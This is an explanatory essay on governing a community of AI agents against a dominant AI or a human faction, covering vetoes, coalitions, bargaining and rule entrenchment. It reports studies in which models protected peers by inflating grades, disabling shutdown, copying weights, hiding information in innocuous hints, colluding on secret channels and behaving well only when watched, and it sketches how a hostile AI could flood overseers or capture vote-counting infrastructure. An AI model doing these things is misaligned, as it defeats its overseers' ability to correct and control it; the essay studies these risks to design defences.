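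Coming from the same company raised the match rate by only 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A community that admits only the best models may therefore have members that fail alike, and a list of their suppliers may not reveal this. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

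More recent models show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models confidently made some of the same mistakes. The main comparison had only 12 shared mistakes, and the result could be due to chance.

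Exam questions can exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes, because a badly written question may mislead every model. Exam results also don't show whether models would turn hostile together or vote alike on a proposal about money. But the fault threshold covers honest mistakes too, and the evidence that models share those is fairly strong.

A community could apply its limit of one third to models instead of members, so that A, C and E together could never hold more than a third of the votes. This would help against a hostile model, and against a developer who had made every copy of a model secretly loyal to himself. Like dividing one vote among copies, it would penalise owners who happen to rent the same model, and it would miss undisclosed relationships.

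### Who holds the human veto

If AI systems can fail together, it makes sense to let people veto any decision, however many AI members support it. Against a hostile A, this veto is stronger than any quota because A can't outvote it.

But A can try to make sure that nobody uses the veto. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a capable system may have a reason to do this even if it cares about human welfare, since keeping people from using a veto need not harm anyone. For example, A could leave the veto in place but send the people 400 harmless proposals a day until they approve everything unread.

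In the faction scenario, the danger comes from whoever holds the veto. If A's director exercises it on behalf of all 100 people, he can block his own removal and every attempt to take the veto away. He can't pass anything alone, but when the community urgently needs a decision, he can demand concessions in return for his consent. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which concerns institutions that could veto dangerous research, calls a veto in the hands of one person dangerous for similar reasons. It recommends that a group decide, and only in cases defined in advance. The community could, for instance, allow a veto only on expulsions, changes to the quota and transfers of more than a tenth of its computing power, although a hostile A could then avoid the veto by transferring 9 percent at a time.

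The size of the group matters in both scenarios. Suppose the community gives five people a key each.

| Keys needed for a veto | People a hostile A must win over to prevent it | People a faction needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

The easier the veto is to use, the better it protects against a hostile system, but the more it helps a faction. A threshold of three of five is a sensible compromise if the community doesn't know which danger is greater. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) call for similar joint control of AI police and military forces, so that no single group can use them for a coup.

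*Resourced Authority* (2026) would spread the decision among everyone whom an AI agent affects. Verified people receive a special currency, which they can spend on authorising the agent or on halting it. The system adds up their contributions by quadratic funding, which squares the sum of the square roots:

$$S=\Bigl(\sum_i\sqrt{x_i}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is what person $i$ spends and $S$ is the resulting support. If 72 people spend one unit each to halt A, their support is 5,184, and a single opponent would have to spend 5,184 units to match it. This protects a large group from one rich member, but it strongly rewards creating fake identities. Someone who divides 100 units equally among four invented people gets a support of 400 instead of 100.

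Others need to be able to challenge how any veto holder uses the veto. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes this point about a body that could block the actions of AI agents running a building. It proposes that the body publish its error rates, log its decisions and let people contest them. A log would also help the community notice if people stopped using their veto.

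### A democracy in which people are the minority

The examples so far have assumed that there are enough people to matter in a vote. Suppose instead that AI systems gain equal votes because they deserve moral consideration, and that the example community's five systems double in number every month. After five months there are 160 systems and still 100 people. *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, a blog post, describes a scenario in which an AI system makes 250 million copies of itself, waits 18 years for them to reach voting age, and becomes president of the United States even though every human votes against it.

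Shulman and Bostrom conclude that democratic principles would entitle such a majority to political control, including control over property and welfare payments. The AI systems could gain this control without breaking any rules or being hostile to people. They might vote for what they need and leave people too little to live on. Besides changing how many votes copies get, society could regulate the mass production of minds that reliably support a cause, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest in their later *Propositions*.

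Like a double majority, a human veto would protect the people in this community however few they became, but it might wrong the AI systems. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who must obey society's rules but has no say in them, and calls it plausible that this wrongs her. Shulman and Bostrom likewise ask whether privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They still think some protection for people could be defensible as a compromise, and they compare it to the costly support that societies give to the elderly and disabled.

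They also suggest creating a large majority of AI systems that want to preserve these protections. People would then need no veto while the systems kept those goals, but without one they would have no defence if developers had got the goals wrong. A veto over only people's lives, basic income and homes would give them some defence and leave the AI majority free to decide most other things. It would also give a human faction less to bargain with than a veto over everything.

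## Whether other AI systems would hold a dominant one in check

People may be too slow or too few to stop A with a veto. But the other AI systems can act as fast as A does, and they have their own reasons to fear it. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks that a great many AIs will probably stop the occasional bad actor and that a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else is much less likely.

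### Coalitions against a would-be ruler

Hendrycks draws on anthropology to suggest that other AI systems might hold a dominant one in check. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever female he chooses. Humans often avoid this because weaker members of a group band together against anyone who tries to rule them, an arrangement the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons also help, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a much stronger one.

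Hendrycks proposes that cooperating AI systems, with human help, form a similar alliance against any AI system that tries to seize power, whether for itself or for a malicious person. He calls the alliance an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective that alone may legitimately use violence. In the example community, B, C, D and E could form one, with 60 votes against A's 40. Hendrycks admits that a Leviathan is useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and that power is often very unevenly distributed. A smaller system may also have no equivalent of the pistol if A has few weaknesses it could exploit.

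Eric Drexler has argued since the 1980s that AI systems can control other AI systems. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how to get reliable work from untrusted systems. Some systems propose plans, others look for flaws in them, and people choose. Specialised systems then carry out the plan in small steps while others monitor them. A deceptive proposal gets through only if every critic misses it or keeps quiet. If each of four critics would expose a bad plan 60 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all four fail in only 2.6 percent of cases, but critics that share the same faults would all fail more often.

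Drexler expects critics to collude only under certain conditions, which designers can avoid. The table compares his conditions with those in the example community.

| Collusion is harder with | Collusion is easier with | The example community |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | Few participants | Five members |
| A plot that fails if anyone defects | A plot that needs only some of them | 51 votes are enough |
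| Different histories and goals | Similar histories and goals | Some members may be copies |
| Restricted communication | Free communication | Members discuss proposals |
| Single decisions, hard to observe | Repeated decisions, easy to observe | Regular votes, public ratings |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Common knowledge of the situation | Everyone knows the rules and weights |

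In every row, the example community has the condition that makes collusion easier. Proof-of-Reputation's public ratings even help conspirators check that their partners have kept their promises. Drexler was writing mainly about systems that answer questions, and his argument is much stronger for those than for a community that votes.

Hendrycks wants AI systems to be able to cooperate openly, whereas Drexler wants to restrict which systems can communicate with each other. If B, C, D and E can organise against A, they can use the same channel to conspire with A or against people. Hendrycks concedes that helping AI systems cooperate would be catastrophic if they turned on humans, but he still finds it plausible that a group with differing goals would be less risky than one powerful system.

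People might not understand what the systems write to one another, even if they read all of it. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had negative inside information about Microsoft that it wasn't allowed to reveal, though it was allowed to discuss the weather. Asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI system based its investment advice on this hint.

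*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, concludes that many competing AIs are better for humanity than a single dominant one in every scenario. One system might stop a rival from exterminating people merely to deny that rival an advantage. People could ally with the friendlier systems. And if one system decided to make everyone happy with drugs, the others could limit the damage.

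These are reasonable points, but Wu defines competition as a situation in which no system can destroy or control another, and assumes that it lasts for a significant time. Wu is therefore comparing a world with a dominant system to one where mutual checks already work, which doesn't show how likely those checks are to work. Wu also expects people to recover their strength while the AI systems fight one another, although a fight over power stations or data centres could do people a lot of harm.

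### How quickly a leader outgrows the rest

A Leviathan fails once A is stronger than everyone else combined. Suppose A starts with 40 percent of the community's total capability and doubles its capability every four months, while the others double theirs every six. After $t$ months, A's share is

$$s(t)=\frac{40\cdot 2^{t/4}}{40\cdot 2^{t/4}+60\cdot 2^{t/6}}$$

A's capability relative to the others' combined capability doubles every 12 months. A passes half of the total capability after about 7 months, but three quarters only after about 26 months and 90 percent after 45. For a long time, A is stronger than the others combined but could still lose a lot by fighting them.

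The others have seven months only if all of them join the coalition. The table shows how much sooner A becomes stronger than the coalition if one member stays neutral, assuming the others start with capabilities of 25, 15, 12 and 8.

| Neutral member | Coalition's capability at the start | Months until A is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 7.0 |
| E | 52 | 4.5 |
| D | 48 | 3.2 |
| C | 45 | 2.0 |
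| B | 35 | A is already stronger |

If E helps A instead of staying neutral, the other three have less than two months. E's votes are never decisive under a quota of 51, but its capability matters a lot here.

The model leaves out the spread of techniques from the leader to its rivals. Wu argues that rivals draw on the same published science and that people leak secrets, so others can often repeat a breakthrough. Putting a breakthrough to use also takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Rivals also need only enough strength to resist the leader, and building that usually takes less time than building enough strength to dominate.

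Suppose the others eventually copy everything A does, so that their combined capability follows the same path as A's after a fixed delay, but starts from 60 instead of 40. If the delay is six months, A's share settles at 65 percent and never reaches three quarters. If the delay is less than about 2.3 months, A's share never reaches half. The speed at which techniques spread can therefore matter more than the leader's growth rate.

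Shared suppliers could change the result in either direction. If all five systems depend on one chip maker, a shortage would slow them all, but A could buy most of the chips and slow only its rivals. The model also counts four systems with a combined capability of 60 as equal to one system with 60. In practice, the four would lose time coordinating, though they might have skills that A lacks.

If the community never changes its voting weights, A still has 40 votes after 26 months, however capable it has become. But the votes protect the others only while A needs the community's consent to do what it wants.

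### Promises that a growing system cannot keep

A and the others might avoid a fight by agreeing on how to share resources. The bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why states fight despite the losses, shows when such an agreement is possible. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to conflict between AI systems and people, but the same reasoning works for conflicts between AI systems.

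Suppose A would win a fight with probability $p$, and fighting would destroy a share $d$ of the disputed resources. If they fight, A gets $p(1-d)$ on average and the others get $(1-p)(1-d)$. These amounts add up to less than the whole, so both sides would always prefer some peaceful division. For example, if A's chance of winning is 40 percent and fighting destroys 20 percent of the resources, A can expect 32 percent and the others 48 percent. Any deal that gives A between 32 and 52 percent is better for both sides than fighting.

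The other systems can have reason to attack A when its chance of winning is about to increase. Suppose there are 100 units to share in each of three years, and a fight reduces this to 80 a year from then on, all of which go to the winner. If the others fight now, they can expect 48 units a year, or 144 in total. If they wait, and A expects a breakthrough that will raise its chance of winning to 95 percent from the second year, they can expect only 4 units a year after that. Even if A gave them all 100 units in the first year, they could expect only 108 in total. A could promise them more in later years, but it would have no reason to keep that promise, so they do better to attack at once.

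Peace is still possible if A grows gradually, as in the earlier example, and its chance of winning equals its share of capability. A has 57 percent of capability after a year, so the others can still secure about 69 units over the last two years by threatening to fight then. A can keep them from attacking now by giving them slightly more than 75 of the first year's 100 units. Goldstein likewise notes research suggesting that rational parties can bargain through gradual shifts in power, and that sudden ones are more dangerous.

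A fight can also break out because the two sides disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and either side may bluff. Foresight Institute warns that others may strike first if they believe a takeover is imminent, even if it is impossible. In trying to check A, the other systems could therefore destroy it even if it were harmless.

Goldstein recommends measuring capabilities better and capping their growth. If A grew no faster than the others, its share would stay at 40 percent and its promises would be easier to believe. But a compromise on the cap is difficult, because any extra growth the others allow A would strengthen its position in the next negotiation.

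### Deals that leave people out

AI systems might find it easier to trust one another than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AI systems could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build a third system to represent them both. People couldn't join such agreements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

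Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems might find a way to make reliable promises to each other without making people any safer. Two systems could respect each other's property while taking everything that belongs to humans. This need not make either system look untrustworthy to the other, just as people don't regard a farmer as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it plausible that a breakthrough will let one system dominate before any balance of power exists.

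Their argument is about systems far more capable than people. As long as AI systems need people to run power stations, make chips or approve decisions, people have bargaining power. Hendrycks would like to preserve this dependence artificially, but he expects competition to erode it because systems that don't need people would be more efficient. A balance among AI systems may therefore protect people for a while, but temporary protection is a poor reason for people to give up their veto.

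### How models treat other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether today's models would check one another. It tested eight models at an invented company, on tasks where following instructions would lead to another AI system being shut down. In some tasks, a model had to grade the other system's work, which was too poor to pass. In others, it had to manage a server holding the other system's weights. Nobody told the models to protect the other system, but all eight sometimes did. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights elsewhere, or behaved correctly only when they thought someone was watching.

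*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had previously worked well with the other system. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other system's weights in up to 97 percent of trials in one condition, and once changed the date on a file so that the file would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that the other system deserved an appeal.

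Earlier research by Google DeepMind suggested that models scheme to save themselves mostly when their instructions stress the importance of a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Potter study, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language. The team doesn't know why the models behave this way. The models may be playing a role, imitating patterns in their training data or applying a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly.

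*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. The original study's most striking figure came from Gemini 3 Flash, whose behaviour has been hard to reproduce. Its results in the replication differed by more than 20 points, and Potter and colleagues also got different results when they tested it again.

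The replication also tested whether the models were loyal to other AI systems in particular, by replacing the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the AI system was not protected significantly more or less than the human. This counts against the idea that AI systems naturally side with one another against people, but a community still can't rely on a supervisor that is lenient with everyone.

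In both studies, models gave more protection to systems with which they had cooperated well. If A spends years helping B, C and D, they may therefore be least willing to give it a bad rating when it matters. The same reluctance might make them refuse an order from A to remove E, but the experiments did not test this.

Better training may change how models protect one another without stopping them from doing so. In a small open model called OLMo-3-7B, the rate of copying another system's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent with later training, but the rate of behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent.

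*COLOSSEUM* (2026) tested groups of agents meant to work towards a common goal. When the researchers gave some of the agents a secret channel, most of the models tended to collude without being asked. This supports Drexler's advice to restrict communication. But agents often planned to collude and then did not act on the plan, so incriminating messages alone do not show that a plot succeeded.

The Hugging Face attack is a less artificial case. METR found no agent that tried to warn a human, although at least twenty asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer. A community that relied on its members to report one another would have received no warning.

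### When a coalition forms in time

The others have to notice A's growth while they are still strong enough to respond. In the growth example, if they measured each system's capability every six months, they would find A at 49 percent the first time and 57 percent the second. They would have only one chance to react before A was stronger than all of them together, and they might miss it if A had hidden some of its abilities.

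The other systems must also be able to act on what they see. Under a quota of 67, A can veto its own expulsion. A lower quota would let them pass the decision, but someone would still have to disconnect A from the computers it uses. They could agree in advance to restrict any member's access to new computing power once it reached 45 percent of total capability. A would reach that share after about three and a half months. An early agreement would also spare them an argument about who should confront A first. But its value depends on honest measurements, and A would have a strong incentive to understate its capability.

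Even members that see the danger may prefer to join A. Suppose the community must divide 100 units of computing power under a quota of 51. B, C and D can pass a division without A, but all three have to agree, and at least one of them will get no more than a third. A needs only one of them, so it can offer that member 34 units and keep 66. If D hesitates, C may accept first, so each has a reason to make a deal with A before the others do.

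However, A may not honour the deal. Once A is strong enough to ignore the community, it no longer needs D and can take the 34 units back. If D understands this, it should prefer a smaller share from partners that will still need it. A can overcome D's doubts by giving it something in advance that A can't easily take back. D may also accept the deal because it cares more about the next few months than about what comes after.

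The agents in the Hugging Face attack followed organisers without any such payment. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that nine of 30 sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to the busiest organiser, often through other agents. However, these agents had similar goals, and agents with competing owners might be harder to recruit.

### When the checking systems answer to the same people

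Mutual checks can work in the faction scenario if the people behind the other systems are not part of the faction. B's owners would have good reason to let B expose A's director. But if one investor secretly controls A, C and D, those systems together have 67 votes and will act together whenever the investor tells them to, even though they look like separate members and may disagree about small matters.

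Using different models would not help, because all three would still obey the same person. Foresight Institute points to the US Constitution, which set institutions against one another so that none could become a tyranny. This works only if the institutions don't all answer to the same people. A community would therefore need to know who controls the systems meant to check a dominant one, as well as who built them.

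A faction could also use a strong Leviathan against an honest member. If the faction controls B, C and D, it can declare an honest A dangerous and expel it with 52 votes. The members' reluctance to harm their partners might slow this down. But the models in the replication protected human colleagues too, so a system might also cover for a director it had worked well with.

A safer rule would let any single member demand an outside investigation but require much more support for an expulsion. Suppose A serves a faction, and each of the other four systems has an even chance of being independent of that faction. B, C and D must all be independent to outvote A, and the chance of that is only 12.5 percent. The chance that at least one of the four is independent, and so could demand an investigation, is about 94 percent. The rule would also work against a hostile A if some member was willing to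 report it. A faction could abuse the rule by demanding endless investigations of its rivals, so the community might have to limit how many each member could request. The investigators would also have to be independent of the faction and able to see the instructions A had received.

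## Who runs the system and who may change its rules

Even an honest investigation achieves nothing unless whoever has to carry out the resulting decision obeys it. Suppose B, C, D and E discover that A serves a faction and vote by 60 to 40 to disconnect it from the shared data centre. If A's owner runs the data centre, the owner may ignore the vote and leave A connected.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose safeguards for large markets of AI agents. They think that AI with a person's full range of abilities might first appear as a network of much weaker agents. Their safeguards include a register of agents, reputation scores and automatic brakes, all of which somebody has to run. The researchers warn that powerful people, or the network itself, could capture this central infrastructure and then disable the safeguards, bypass them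 or use them as weapons. They want the people who run it to be accountable and incorruptible, but don't explain how to achieve this.

Reid and colleagues also warn that groups of agents could take control of shared infrastructure, but they don't examine cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, which leaves out much of the faction scenario.

### Ways to win without a majority

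The company that hosts a community of AI agents can usually set its rules. Lee and colleagues suggest that hosts could use this power to protect weaker agents, for instance by changing rules that let dominant agents exploit them. A host could just as easily favour the dominant agents. A hostile agent that broke into the servers could hold back another agent's vote until after the deadline, or read sealed votes before casting its own. The host could do both without breaking in, and could also raise an agent's fees until it left. If agents sign their votes and each keep a copy of the record, nobody can alter a vote unnoticed, but the host can still delay one.

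Whoever keeps the membership list can change the result of a vote without altering any votes. Tomašev and colleagues propose admitting an agent to the market only after tying its identity to a legal owner, and revoking the credentials of agents that breach trust. If the registrar suspends C and E on a false charge, and the community counts only active members, A has a majority, with 40 of 77 votes. A hostile A could get this result by planting evidence against C and E. A faction that controls the registrar could act less visibly by leaving applications from independent newcomers unanswered. Counting suspended members in the total, as with disabled members, would remove part of the danger.

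If votes depend on reputation, someone could shift them by changing the scoring software. For example, if the software squared each reputation before dividing up the votes, A's share would rise from 40 to 60 percent. The change could pass for a technical adjustment, since designers of reputation systems try out different formulas. A hostile A might offer to maintain the software and include the change in a useful update. In the faction scenario, A's owner might already employ the programmers.

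If ratings were public, any member could recompute the scores and notice the change. But Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some of the monitoring secret, because agents that know the limits will stay just below them. That is a good reason to hide what triggers an investigation, but a poor one for hiding how the community calculates votes.

The last point of control is enforcement. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that automatically slow or stop agents in certain situations, such as when their transactions suddenly speed up or one group buys up too many resources. If A were hostile, it could flood B with small orders until B's circuit breaker stopped B. People with access to the controls could halt the whole community an hour before a vote they expected to lose. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents deposit money, which they would forfeit if an AI overseer found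 that they had acted maliciously. If that overseer is a copy of A, every other member's deposit is at risk.

### Licences to run

Building enforcement into the chips is one way to make it depend on a vote. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should need a signed licence to run. The licence names the model, limits its computing power and has an end date. The chip itself checks the licence, so the agent can't escape the limit by going offline. If nobody renews the licence, the agent stops. Such chips exist only as prototypes.

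People decide on the licence by spending their special currency for or against the agent, and quadratic funding again determines the support on each side. The computing power that the agent receives is then

$$\beta=\min\bigl(\Gamma,\ \rho(S^{+}-S^{-})\bigr)$$

Here $S^{+}$ and $S^{-}$ are the support for and against, $\rho$ converts the difference into computing power, and $\Gamma$ is a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise. Suppose 60 of the example community's 100 people spend one unit each in favour of A, and 40 spend one unit each against. Support is then 3,600 for and 1,600 against, a difference of 2,000. If each point of difference is worth an hour of computing and the ceiling is 1,500 hours, A gets 1,500 hours, and would get no more even if it persuaded all 100 people.

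Starting an agent requires a larger margin of support than keeping it running. If the required margins are 1,500 and 500, agent A can start with 60 supporters. If five of them later change sides, A's margin falls to 1,000, which is too small to start A but enough to keep it running. The lower requirement for continuing prevents A from being constantly switched on and off, but it also gives A an advantage once it is running.

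The ceiling protects people against a persuasive A, and the currency, which only people hold, keeps AI systems from voting on their own licences. Neither helps much against a faction that controls the signing key. Chandra and colleagues say that whoever holds this key is the governing authority, and they suggest dividing it among several representatives or giving it to a regulator. Whoever certifies the ceiling has similar power, because they can set a rival's ceiling close to zero.

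Chandra and colleagues think a community can govern an agent this way only if the people affected form an identifiable group, with some for the agent and some against. The agent's impact also has to depend on computing power, its harm has to be largely reversible, and somebody has to be able to check the outcomes. An agent that distributes electricity in a city meets these conditions well. A general chatbot doesn't, because it has no definable community, and neither does a weapon, because nobody can undo what it does.

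An AI system that could permanently seize the data centre would fail the reversibility test too, so the community would have to restrict it before it became that powerful. An agent may also influence the people who vote on its licence, a problem that Chandra and colleagues leave unsolved. They expect agents to cultivate a good reputation for this purpose, and their remedies, such as basing compensation on verified harm instead of opinion, only limit the damage.

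### If a simple majority may change the quota

Suppose the example community passes ordinary proposals with 51 votes but requires 67 to expel a member. A and D want to expel B and have 52 votes. They can first pass an ordinary proposal that lowers the quota for expulsions to 51, and then expel B. The higher quota has cost them one extra vote. If $q$ is the quota for a decision and $a$ is the quota for changing $q$, a patient coalition needs only

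$$\min(q,a)$$

Raising $a$ to 67 doesn't help if 51 votes can lower it again, so changing $a$ must also take 67 votes. Lawyers call a clause that is harder to change than ordinary rules "entrenched". The 67-vote requirement must also cover every other route to the same result. Otherwise A and D, with 52 votes, could give themselves more voting weight, admit friendly members or replace the software that counts the votes.

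But a quota of 67 gives A a veto, so A could keep any entrenched clause that favours it. The community could instead require 51 votes and the consent of four of the five members. A and D then can't change anything without two other members, while B, C, D and E can act without A. Any two members could still block a repair, even if they belong to the same faction. The rule also depends on an accurate membership list, because false identities would weaken it.

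Entrenching the wrong rules can do harm when conditions change, but fixed rules did better than voted ones in one game played by AI agents. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that six agents voted on with rules that a search program had found in advance and the agents couldn't change. Each agent received ten tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pool, which grew by half and was then split equally. The fixed rules told agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who didn't. Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on a scale with a practical maximum of about 0.6, while groups that voted on their rules scored 0.376.

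The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter and contributing destroyed value. Groups whose fixed rules still made agents contribute scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for groups that could amend their rules. All the agents ran on one model, so the exact scores may not carry over to others. But the result is a reason to entrench only the procedure, such as who votes and how the community counts votes, and to leave policies open to ordinary votes.

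A compulsory delay before a rule changes gives the losing side time to organise or leave, time that Steem's users didn't have. If any change to the quota required two votes a month apart, A and D would have to keep their coalition together for a month while B told everyone their plan. The delay would also keep a bad rule in place for a month, which matters more in a community where AI systems act within seconds.

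### When language models write the rules

Experiments suggest that AI members may not notice what a rule will do to them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needed seven fish a round, and any agent that ran out of fish and savings dropped out for good. The agents could propose laws as short computer programs. The system tested each program on a copy of the game and showed the agents a summary of its effects. If a majority approved, the law ran in every later round and could remove a member.

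When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75 percent of runs with laws and 52.5 percent without, but this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. When there were too few fish for five agents, nobody starved in 2.5 percent of runs with laws and in none without. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the share to 15 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Starting with a full treasury raised it to 27.5 percent, and in almost all of the runs where nobody starved, all five agents were still in the group.

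Agents often proposed laws to remove someone but rarely passed them. To find out why, Rehm showed different versions of one such law to voters from eight models. Only 8 percent of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, compared with 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed no effects. A gap remained even when voters could read the whole program and most of them could describe the removal in their own words.

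While the data centre has room to spare, A could propose that any member with fewer than 20 votes must leave if capacity ever runs short. C, D and E might agree because the rule harms nobody yet. A could then cause a shortage, which would force out C, D and E and leave A with 40 of the remaining 65 votes. A delay between a vote and its effects can make a harmful rule easier to pass. The community should vote again when a rule is about to affect someone, and let the affected members take part.

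The instructions that members receive matter even more. In Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Someone who can edit E's instructions may be able to make E vote itself out of the community, and the vote would look to outsiders like a voluntary sacrifice.

AI members may also be reluctant to punish one another. In Niranjani and colleagues' 30 runs with voting, no agent proposed that members pay to punish free riders. The researchers conclude that a self-governing group hesitates to make rules that punish its own members. This goes a little too far, since the agents' rules they cite include a 5 percent penalty for low contributions. But both experiments suggest that a community can't count on its AI members to pass tough rules against a dominant one.

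Drafting good principles seems easier. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had six families of language models write 40 constitutions for a community of AI agents. In each session, one model played every delegate, including, in some sessions, an adversary called the Hegemon. One draft prohibited concentrating processing power in a single entity for universal control. Another created an elected ombudsman who could temporarily stop harmful actions. All 40 prohibited a form of "digital slavery".

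The drafts tended to leave out provisions about humans unless the task mentioned humans, which is a serious gap. The content also varied by model, with one family devoting half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression and another devoting 12 percent. A faction could therefore shape a constitution just by choosing which model writes the first draft. Nobody had to live under these constitutions, so the experiment can't show whether the ban on concentrated power would have stopped anyone. *NomicLaw* (2025) has the same limitation. Its agents earn points when others vote for their proposed laws, but the laws never take effect.

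### Separating who proposes, decides and enforces

A community can give these powers to different bodies so that capturing one of them isn't enough to change the rules. One body might propose changes, the members vote on them, and an outside operator carry them out. Suppose a faction has a 20 percent chance of capturing each of the three, independently of the others. It then has a 0.8 percent chance of capturing all three but a 49 percent chance of capturing at least one, which may be enough to obstruct the rest. Separation therefore protects better against a faction that wants to change the rules than against one that wants to block changes. If all three bodies rely on the same AI model, a hostile model might capture them together.

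*AgentCity* applies the separation of powers to economies of AI agents. It criticises an earlier system for having only a legislature, without adversarial tests of its laws or a blockchain to enforce them. According to Rehm, *AgentCity* reports no completed evaluation, so it is unknown whether its design works better.

It also matters how much power the system's owner has given up. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six levels. The paper is mainly about companies and governments that let the public decide questions about AI, but the levels also fit a company that hosts the example community.

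| Level | What the members' vote does | What the host still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or there is no vote | Everything |
| 1 | Advises the host | Whether to ask and whether to follow the advice |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision | A veto or changes, under a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Binds the host | When to hold a vote and about what |
| 4 | Binds the host and takes place automatically under set conditions | The rules for holding votes |
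| 5 | Also decides the rules for holding votes | Nothing in the area concerned |

At level 2, the host can stop a hostile A that has won a vote, but a faction inside the host can also overrule everyone else. At level 5, the host has no such power, and whoever captures the vote can also rewrite the rules. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to a higher level before the voting process is good enough. They allow different levels for different decisions, so the host could keep a veto over giving A more computing power but have no say in the quota.

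### Emergency powers that expire

If A attacks the data centre at night, someone must be able to act before the members can vote. The example community could let a security officer suspend any member's access to the computers for 48 hours, after which the suspension would end unless three of the other four members confirmed it. The suspended member should keep its vote in the meantime. Otherwise, the officer could stop B from voting by suspending it just before an important ballot.

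Time limits alone don't stop abuse, because the officer could declare a new emergency every 48 hours. A second suspension for the same reason should therefore require a vote. The officer also shouldn't decide when the emergency is over. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, a fully halted market restarts once the problem has been classified and, if necessary, contained. If the person who ordered the halt also classifies the problem, they could prolong the halt indefinitely.

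A hostile A may just behave well for 48 hours, which would be easy for an AI system. If the members then can't agree, the suspension ends and A is free. The licences that Chandra and colleagues propose avoid this problem because A has to stop when its licence runs out unless the members agree to renew it. The community could use licences for systems it has reason to fear and short suspensions for everyone else. But a faction could then shut down an honest member just by blocking an agreement to renew its licence.

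### Safeguards against the people in charge

Even with all these rules, some people can still change A itself. If A's director can retrain it overnight, the community may be applying its rules to a different system from the one it admitted. Forethought proposes requiring several people to approve access to models without the usual safeguards, and several to review all code used in developing a model. Different teams should control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work. The security measures have to work against the most senior executives, because they are the most likely to demand exceptions.

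Forethought also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code computed from its weights, immediately after training and storing copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If the example community held A's fingerprint, it could check before each major vote whether A's weights had changed. This would reveal an overnight retraining, but not a change in A's instructions or a secret loyalty present from the start.

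Outside auditors would look for such loyalties, and Forethought wants them to see the model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. If a company refuses this access, its own staff could do the full audit while outsiders do a more limited one. That is better than nothing, but staff who found such a loyalty would have to accuse people they depend on for their jobs.

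Employees who discover a plot need secure ways to report it and protection from retaliation. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks them for help with a coup. These alerts would help against a faction, but a hostile A could send false ones about any director who tried to restrain it. An alert should therefore start an inquiry but should not be enough to remove anyone.

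Forethought advises buying critical systems from several providers, as long as they did not all use AI from the same developer to design their products. Otherwise, that developer could have compromised all of those products. In the example community, B, C and D could come from three companies whose programmers all relied on A. The community would have to ask each supplier which AI it used, and check the answers.

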